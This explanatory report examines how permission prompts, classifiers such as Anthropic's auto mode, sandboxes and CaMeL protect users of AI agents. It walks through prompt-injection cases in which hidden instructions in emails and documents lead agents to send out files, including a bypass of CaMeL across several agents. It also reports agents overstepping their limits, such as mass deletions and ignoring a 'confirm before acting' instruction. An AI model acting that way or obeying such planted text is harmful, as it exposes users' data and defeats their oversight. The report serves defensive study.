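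About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so most of the failure was there from the start. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, and others may never have considered reading prompts part of the job. The volunteers who tested the Cumulative Consent Ledger did better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. But their only task was to judge requests, half of which were malicious. Anthropic's testers had to catch one dangerous command while coding, which is closer to how people use agents.

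The 13.6% rate may not apply to real users. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a result that favored the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own work, just as people using their own bank passwords were more cautious in the browser experiment described earlier.

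Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier blocked in this experiment, so it is hard to know how many refusals came from recognizing danger. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

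The dangerous prompt also looked like all the others, so the experiment tested permission prompts rather than interrupting alerts. An alert that appears rarely, looks different and explains what seems wrong might do much better, as Firefox's phishing warning did. Anthropic could have tested this by showing some testers an alert whenever the classifier flagged an action, but it reports no such comparison.

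### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and the rate was 97% in its August figures. The company says most of these prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve them without reading.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence that repeated prompts wear down users' attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous requests approves 99.9% of them all, while someone who approves everything without looking approves 100%. The actual rate of 97% is lower than both, presumably because users also refuse harmless actions they don't want. It is almost no evidence of how they treat dangerous ones, much as Chrome's click-through rate for certificate warnings was weak evidence about attacks.

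The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer unwanted actions. Auto mode became available between the two measurements, so the people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those who answered them in March.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything Claude puts in front of them. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a task, and the user can review it before the work starts. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command. The gap is therefore partly due to what users are judging, and not only to how carefully they read.

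Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with rules that let shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these users may have had a good reason, such as running the agent where it could do little damage, but they still lost any protection the skipped prompts would have given them.

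### What developers report

The October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues found that some practitioners had become habituated to permission prompts and some deliberately chose when to pay attention to them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another thought the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

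At the same time, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Three of the 18 interviewees said they are less attentive when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Being selective is sensible because attention is limited, but it works only if people spot the risky request among the routine ones. Habituation makes that harder, and attackers have good reason to make their requests look routine.

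People are also poor judges of their own attention. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, yet only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. The testers and survey respondents were different groups, however, and the survey relied on volunteers from professional networks and online communities, who may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

Reports of damage show what can happen when users stop reviewing what agents do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports about agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking. In 158 of them, an agent caused confirmed harm, such as deleting a home folder or leaking a password. Another 49 reports demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without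 showing that it had done damage.

The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user enough to judge the action, as with `make clean && make`. At least six cases involved both problems.

Zhong and colleagues blamed users less often than the software around the model, which they blamed in 218 cases. They blamed the model itself in 168, and many cases were counted under more than one cause. Users sometimes turned off restrictions that got in the way of legitimate work. One user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

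The reports can't show how common such accidents are, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works. They also can't show how much damage prompts would have prevented in the 80 cases with automatic approval. If those users had behaved like Anthropic's testers, most would have approved the harmful action anyway.

### Standing permissions

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent was working. They argue that every remedy for the fatigue these prompts cause has a drawback. The most common way to reduce prompts is to let users permanently approve a type of action, for example with an "always allow" button, but this also covers later actions that may be dangerous.

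A user who clicks "always allow" a few times a week gives the agent steadily more freedom, and few people go back to withdraw a permission that is causing no trouble. Only two of the 21 products let users narrow permissions again. Wang and colleagues suggest notifying users when their past choices have significantly widened what the agent can do. Permissions that expire at the end of a task would be simpler, but the prompts would return with the next task.

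Asking users to write their own rules in advance has not clearly worked better. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' rules stopped fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than deciding on each action individually or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they were still prompted, and they approved most of the excessive actions.

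A system could instead learn from a user's past decisions and stop asking when it expects a yes. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicts approvals with 85.1% accuracy, but in Claude Code, a program that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time. More seriously, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure, in which case the system would make a permanent rule out of decisions the user made without paying attention.

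### Approving whole plans

Reviewing one plan takes less effort than reviewing 50 commands, and users seem more willing to object to plans. This makes plan approval a good way to catch misunderstandings. If a user wants a few files tidied up but the agent plans to reorganise the whole folder, the user can correct the plan before the agent acts.

Approving a plan in advance is much weaker against prompt injection, because the user approves the plan before the agent has read the attacker's text. In the inbox example, the plan would be to open the morning's emails and summarise them, and no careful reader would object. The agent reads the attacker's instruction to forward the tax return only after the user has approved the plan. Approval can stop this only if separate software keeps the agent to the plan, and then the protection comes more from the software than from the user's attention.

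Users may also want to check an agent's work along the way. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. An early mistake can ruin all the work that follows, so a check halfway through may save time even though it interrupts the agent. But these preferences don't show that people catch more attacks this way.

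### Asking less often

Removing prompts involves a trade-off, since users may read the remaining ones more carefully but can no longer stop the actions that go ahead without one. Suppose that users currently refuse a share a of all dangerous actions. After the change, prompts cover only a share s of the dangerous actions, but users refuse a larger share b of those. The change stops more dangerous actions if:

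s × b > a

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If showing fewer prompts kept the refusal rate at 17%, prompting users about more than 29% of dangerous actions would stop more of those actions than prompting tired users about all of them. To improve on the average refusal rate of 13.6%, the prompts would have to cover more than 80% of dangerous actions. The benefit of showing fewer prompts therefore depends on how tired users are and how well the system chooses what to ask about.

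Even if the remaining prompts covered every dangerous action, users who refused 17% of those actions would still let about five out of six through. Asking less often helps much more if it also gives people a reason to take each prompt seriously. Wang and colleagues favour asking only about actions that seem risky. They say that no product had adopted this approach as of April 2026, but Anthropic had already described auto mode by then, which also sorts actions by risk. However, auto mode normally blocks the risky ones and asks the user only if the agent gets stuck.

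Another approach is to postpone the review. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen and accepted them. The user reviews all the changes together at the end of a session and can undo them. The agent can also undo its own mistakes during the session. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed less input from the user and succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before.

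The researchers also tried 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked like part of the task, so protection depended on the user spotting them in the final review. Users could be as tempted to skim a long list of changes at the end of a session as a series of prompts, but the list shows them what the agent did to the files, which a command may hide.

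Users can review file deletions and edits afterward because the system can keep the originals, but the system cannot take back a password that the agent has already sent to an attacker. YoloFS therefore still interrupts the user when a program tries to read something sensitive, such as a private key that gives access to other computers. The request names the file, so a user who sees a build tool trying to read a private key is more likely to notice a problem than one who sees only the build command.

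## Controls that do not depend on the user's judgement

A prompt about a private key protects the key only if the user refuses. A developer can instead make it impossible for the agent to read the key, or have a classifier decide each time. Taking away access stops every attack that needs the key, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A classifier only makes each attack less likely to work, and the attacker can try again. If a classifier misses a share m of attacks, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets past it is:

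1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts at data theft. If attempts were independent, 12 would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, and 40 would give about a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks one version of an attack will probably block similar ones. But if the agent has no access to the key, repeated attempts cannot make it leak the key.

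### Sandboxes and allowlists

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can do, so the restrictions apply even if an attacker fully controls the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, describes the sandbox in Claude Code. Once the user turns it on, the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, and can connect only to network destinations on an allowlist. If a command tries to send a file anywhere else, the connection fails without the user having to decide anything.

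A sandboxed agent can still do harm within its boundary. The command `make clean && make` could delete a project's source code, because the agent has to be able to write to the project folder. A practitioner at the security company Sophos points out in SC Media that a sandboxed agent with passwords and internet access can still leak the passwords, and that some agents have escaped their sandboxes. Data can also leak through an allowed destination if an attacker can collect it there, which was a flaw in Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork. A sandbox would barely help in the inbox example, because the assistant forwards the tax return with the email tool the user wants it to have.

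Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. SC Media reports that most sandboxes are off by default, and these drawbacks may be the reason.

Allowlists of recipients are also hard to maintain. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a monitor that used one and examined the 22 runs in which it raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient only in the free text of a request, which the allowlist did not use. Two of those 15 also contained a real mistake, such as a payment to an account called "UNKNOWN_IBAN".

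Developers can also keep passwords away from the agent. The agent asks for a tool by name, and a separate program adds the password, makes the request and returns the result. SC Media warns that if the agent still writes the web address, an attacker can have the request and its password sent to a server the attacker controls. A stricter design fixes each tool's address in advance, so the agent can only choose a tool and fill in its parameters. The attacker then cannot get the password, but may still get the data the tools return. The SC Media author found no single project that provides all of this.

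### Withholding one of the three conditions

Denying the inbox assistant any one of private data, untrusted content or outward communication would prevent data theft but make the assistant less useful. Without access to old mail, it could not find documents for its user. If it read only messages from known contacts, it would miss enquiries from strangers, and an attacker could still write from a contact's hijacked account.

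The third option is to let the assistant draft emails but not send them, and to stop it from loading images or links. This seems the least disruptive for email, but it still relies on the user's judgement, because the user has to press "send" on every message and may approve drafts as carelessly as they approve prompts.

SC Media describes a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems and changing anything outside itself. The last ability covers deletions and payments as well as messages, so the rule also addresses harms other than theft.

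The ability an agent loses can vary by task. For example, it could lose the ability to send as soon as it opens a stranger's email and regain it in the next session. This works only if the agent keeps nothing from the email after the session ends. SC Media compares a poisoned entry in an agent's memory to a backdoor that loads every time. If the agent saves the attacker's instruction in a note today and reads the note tomorrow, when it can send again, the two sessions together meet all three conditions.

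### CaMeL and the separation of plan and data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent read untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two language models. For a request to summarise the morning's inbox, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows the result. It never reads the emails.
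2. Separate software runs the program and stores the emails as data.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call.

The stranger's instruction to forward the tax return reaches only the quarantined model. If that model follows the instruction, it can at worst write a false summary, because the program has no step that forwards anything.

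The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take, but untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps it carries out. If the user says "pay any invoice that arrived this morning", an attacker only has to send an invoice. The security policies are meant to catch cases like this. A policy could forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it, but someone has to decide who has that permission.

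In its first tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and office messaging, while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later evaluations found larger drawbacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a defense from the same family as CaMeL reduced successful attacks on an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.4% to 0.3%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.2% to 28.1%. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defenses that only filter or reword what the model reads.

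The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. One agent read the database, and another, the coordinator, put the summary into a sentence telling the third agent what to send. The third agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction. The model then added a step that emailed the data, even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

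The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. They tested it with five language models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The average for individually protected agents was close to zero even though the researchers had already found an attack that defeated them. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models, which suggests it may shrink as models improve.

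According to SC Media, no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, has adopted CaMeL. Lack of flexibility may be one reason. Michael and Roesner note that such designs struggle to adapt while a task is running. A coding agent often decides what to do next by reading an error message, which is difficult if the model that makes the plan is not allowed to read the message.

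### Rules that users write in advance

A company can't write a single set of policies like CaMeL's that suits everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too strict for someone who books through a small travel agency and too permissive for someone who never wants to share the details.

Users could write their own rules, but separate software between the agent and its tools has to enforce them, because to the model a rule is just more text. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting emails from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

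Yan's August 2026 experiment tested enforced rules on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action individually. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand and passed some on to the user. The third group set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

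| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules clearly reduced the number of prompts but not the total time, which included writing the rules. Completion of the required actions was high in every group, at 94.1% with individual approval and 96.9% with automated review.

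The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Participants who reviewed every action individually approved only 40.3%. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, users had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of these actions without blocking any legitimate ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one. Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants didn't know in advance what the agent would try to do.

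The automated reviewer was better at spotting overreach than the table suggests. It flagged all seven overreach actions for the user to decide on, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the tasks required. Users then approved 46.1% of the overreach. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three required actions. Some of the overreach was welcome, however. In the individual approval group, 88% of people accepted one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

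The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and used none of the participants' own data or money. The agent overreached without an attacker's involvement. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, but the result was similar among the original participants. It is unclear why people with rules approved so much more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, although they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups.

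Software also has to work out which tools each rule covers, so even a "never" rule can fail if the software misclassifies a tool. In Yan's system, a language model sorts tools by reading their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

### What researchers propose and what companies offer

Michael and Roesner's survey, published in July 2026, covers 21 research proposals that give individual users control over an agent's permissions. Twelve proposals require little effort from the user. Eleven express rules in a precise formal language, which leaves less room for misinterpretation. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, through ordinary code or by asking the user, rather than letting a language model decide. No proposal does all three. Only six clearly allow users to change or withdraw a permission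 later, and none has a proof that its enforcement software is correct.

The five commercial agents in the survey were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. They were generally better at letting users change permissions, but they tended to make users choose between frequent prompts and letting a language model decide for them. OpenAI's Codex let users turn automated review on or off for all tools at once, but not for individual tools. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode, since discontinued, had no permission settings for its remote browser and could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere.

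Michael and Roesner tested these products from the outside, so they could not see how the software enforced its rules. Some details will also have changed since then. The survey still shows that few users can choose a control that would protect them without constant prompts.

### How auto mode reviews actions

Auto mode in Claude Code is the best-documented commercial system that lets a model decide instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, not just the plans Anthropic switched in August. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

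The system first scans what the agent reads for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the model's input, so the warning goes to the agent and not the user. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without further review. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier before it runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision and keeps an attacker's text out of its input. But the classifier can't determine where the agent got some of its information, such as whether an agent that deletes "job abc123" looked up that name or made it up.

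A quick first stage flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less disruptive but also causes it to miss more dangerous actions. "Overeager" actions are those where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized, such as deleting shared files during a clean-up. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of these, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The company admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

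When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system goes back to prompting the user. This limits how often a hijacked agent can try to get past the classifier.

### Anthropic's evidence for auto mode

Besides the experiment in which the classifier far outperformed 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic reports several other results in favor of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks, so it could not have fitted the classifier to them. In that group, the improved classifier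 caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

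These percentages could be misleading because they cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Those flagging rates are hypothetical, but Anthropic does not publish the real ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. Some people in manual mode had rules that let most commands run without a prompt, so their sessions are not a pure test of human review.

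Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models were almost as resistant without auto mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides very little evidence of how well the classifier works.

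OpenAI's product provides better evidence that automated review helps against prompt injection. In the same evaluation, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automated review, a reduction of more than two thirds.

Even with a perfect score on 72 scenarios, many untested attacks could still succeed. The attacks in the test had also been developed against an older Claude model and were not adapted to the models tested. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack in August 2026 that got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs.

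Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these results. It promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models working for hours, and reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. That doesn't make the data wrong, but the company chose which comparisons to run and publish. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

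### Independent tests of auto mode

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test mentioned earlier, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions. The test used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not.

Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier, because they were file edits within the project. When the agent could not find the usual command for a clean-up task, it often edited the files directly, with the same effect. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests deliberately difficult. The test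 also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic reported the improvements it made with Apollo.

Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with the trial runs described earlier on two benchmarks. They replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product as sold. On 682 tasks with various dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with trial runs. On the 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command concealed the damage, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% with trial runs.

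Trial runs add only about half a second to each approved command. However, a malicious program could detect that it is in a trial and do nothing harmful until later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this. Because a language model makes the final decision, trial runs make harm less likely but do not rule it out.

### What still needs the user

Only the user can settle some questions, such as whether the tax return was meant for the new accountant or whether a purchase was a surprise gift. Most of the false alarms from the recipient allowlist were of this kind, because the user had approved the recipient in a form the software could not use. Blocking all these actions would make the agent less useful, while allowing them all would let an attacker choose the recipient.

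Technical controls can make prompts rare enough for users to take them seriously. An email assistant could send attachments freely to addresses on a list it cannot edit, and ask the user only about new ones. The user would see a prompt when an accountant's address first appeared, and probably never again for that address. The list would not stop an attacker who had taken over an account already on it.

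Warnings also remain useful as a backup because no deployed control prevents every harmful action. Sandboxes still let the agent use its legitimate tools, and classifiers miss some attacks. SC Media cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defenses tested. But Yan's participants approved almost half of the overreaching actions that the automated reviewer had correctly flagged, so asking the user is a poor backup where blocking the action would be enough.

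Anthropic now uses a stricter rule for data theft. Auto mode's classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier still has to recognise the theft, but once it does, the user can no longer let the data out with a reflexive click.

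## Whether companies warn users instead of fixing the flaw

Anthropic's rule against sending secrets to outside destinations takes a decision away from the user. Some critics say that AI companies more often leave the decision to users, publishing a warning about a flaw the companies should have fixed. If so, the warning has replaced a structural fix, which would have protected users whatever they decided.

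### Displacement and blame

People who make this criticism often combine the claim that a warning reduces the effort a company puts into a fix with the claim that it shifts blame or legal responsibility to the user. Either can be true without the other. For example, a company can work hard on a fix while telling users that any losses are their own fault.

The claim about effort is about cause and effect:

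effect of the warning = P(fixed within a year, with a warning) − P(fixed within a year, same flaw without a warning)

Warnings displace fixes if companies are less likely to fix a flaw when they warn users about it than when they don't. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same flaw, so a researcher would have to compare similar flaws, or study an event such as a new law that made some companies add warnings. Internal records could also help, for instance if they showed that engineers had closed a bug report because a help page already covered the risk.

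Simply comparing fix rates for flaws with and without warnings would be misleading, because companies have more reason to warn about flaws they can't easily fix. For example, companies might fix 90% of 100 easy flaws and 20% of 100 hard ones within a year, whether or not they warn users. If they warn about 10 of the easy flaws and 80 of the hard ones, they will have fixed 28% of the flaws they warned about and 77% of the others. This would look like strong evidence that companies warn users instead of fixing flaws, even though the warnings had no effect on what was fixed.

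No study appears to have measured whether warning users causes AI agent companies to leave flaws unfixed. The evidence consists of individual cases, which show what a company did but not what it would have done without the warning. It might have fixed the flaw or delayed the product, but it might also have launched the same product without disclosing the risk.

Blame is easier to study because companies sometimes state in writing who is responsible. Google's statement that users are responsible for what Gemini does during a task is direct evidence of an attempt to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show how hard Google's engineers are working to fix the flaw. Replies to bug reports, refused refunds and court rulings would also be evidence of how blame is assigned.

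### Claude Cowork

A researcher reported the flaw in Claude Cowork to Anthropic before the company launched the product. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger found a way to get private data out of the closed environment where Claude runs code. The environment could reach only a short list of internet addresses, but an attacker could collect data through one of them. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, says that he reported this to Anthropic on 25 October and that the company closed the report within an hour. Anthropic considered the problem a model safety issue, outside the scope of its programme for security bugs.

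On 30 October, Anthropic told Rehberger that this had been a mistake and that such reports were in scope. According to SecurityWeek, the correction came after he had published his findings.

Anthropic had already acknowledged in its documentation that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data out. It recommended that users monitor Claude and stop it if it used or accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger proposed letting the environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account, a fix that would not depend on anyone watching.

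Anthropic launched a research preview of Cowork, an agent for people who don't write code, on 12 January 2026, 79 days after his report. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* says the company presented it as a way to reorganise downloads or turn the files in a folder into a spreadsheet. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned prompt injection and said agent safety was still an active area of development. A help page advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

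On the day of the launch, Willison (2026) objected in *First impressions of Claude Cowork* that it was not fair to ask "regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the flaw Rehberger had reported also existed in Cowork. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a hidden instruction in a document makes the agent send a confidential loan estimate to an attacker without asking for approval.

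The demonstration also shows that the advice to watch for suspicious actions could have helped very little. A user had to expand an entry in the agent's list of commands to see the theft in detail, and then realise that a request to one of Anthropic's own addresses was the problem. In the HAT-Lab study, most people missed attacks that were much easier to check.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for its main demonstration, but a more capable model was also vulnerable. In a second test, PromptArmor extracted customer records through Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes as Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

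TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic first emphasised the user's responsibility to monitor the agent, but by 16 January had confirmed plans to update Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The update was to change how the machine interacted with the vulnerable service.

It is unclear whether or when Anthropic fully closed the path. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a personal blog post, says an update in mid-February partly fixed it, but Anthropic does not seem to have confirmed this. Oasis Security later described an attack that took data from ordinary Claude chats through the same file service. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that when Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the part that let attackers slip in hidden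 instructions and was still working on the rest. So even if the February update protected Cowork, a similar path apparently remained open in another Claude product.

This sequence fits displacement well, since Anthropic knew about the flaw, had a specific proposal for fixing it, and launched a product for a wider public with advice to be careful. But haste could explain the same facts. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said it built Cowork in about a week and a half. Anthropic also didn't rely on warnings alone. Cowork ran in a sandbox with restricted network access, and the attack exploited a gap in that restriction. Showing displacement would require evidence that Anthropic delayed closing the gap because it had already warned users.

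The case that Anthropic shifted blame to users is stronger. The help page gave ordinary users a task that would have been hard for a specialist, and Anthropic's first public response reportedly pointed to that task. But the company had accepted in October that it was responsible for fixing flaws of this kind. PromptArmor's demonstration had no real victim, so it can't show whether Anthropic would have refused to help one.

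### The companies' case for warning

Willison objected to the advice but also thought Anthropic was being honest. A company can filter out many attacks, but it can't guarantee that nobody will find a new one. Until it can, users need to know about the risk to decide whether they want the product. PromptArmor gave a similar reason for publishing its demonstration, which it hoped would help users recognise the suspicious actions Anthropic had mentioned.

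Companies can also argue that a warning is only one of several layers of defense. Suppose a sandbox stops 90 of 100 attacks and a warning stops one of the remaining ten. The warning is a poor control by itself, but it reduces successful attacks by a tenth with little effort. That benefit shrinks if the warning makes people trust the agent more, as warnings seemed to do in HAT-Lab.

This is a good defense of using the help page to warn people about prompt injection in general, which has no complete fix, but a weaker one of relying on that warning instead of blocking a specific way to steal data. Restricting Cowork to the user's own account did not require solving prompt injection, and it would have stopped this theft even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

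The argument that warnings are one layer of defense among several also requires the other layers to exist. One way to test a warning is to ask whether users would still need it after the company had made every repair it knew how to make. They would still need to be told that agents can fall for hidden instructions, but advice to watch for data leaving through a known gap would be unnecessary once the company closed the gap.

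### Microsoft's notice about Windows agents

Microsoft faced similar criticism two months before Cowork launched. In November 2025, it described a Windows setting that lets agents work in the background with the user's apps and files on its support page *Experimental Agentic Features*. Microsoft warned that malicious content in a document or app could override an agent's instructions and lead to stolen data or installed malware, and advised people to turn the setting on only if they understood these risks.

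Ars Technica collected reactions in *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines and pilfer data* (2025). Earlence Fernandes, who researches AI security at the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that permission prompts fail to protect people who don't understand them or get used to clicking "yes". Another critic, Reed Mideke, argued that the industry did not know how to stop prompt injection and was shifting liability to the user.

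Microsoft had other protections besides the notice. The setting was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and agents ran under separate accounts with limited permissions. Someone who never read the page was still safe from these risks if the setting stayed off, whereas someone who misses a warning on a feature that is already running is exposed.

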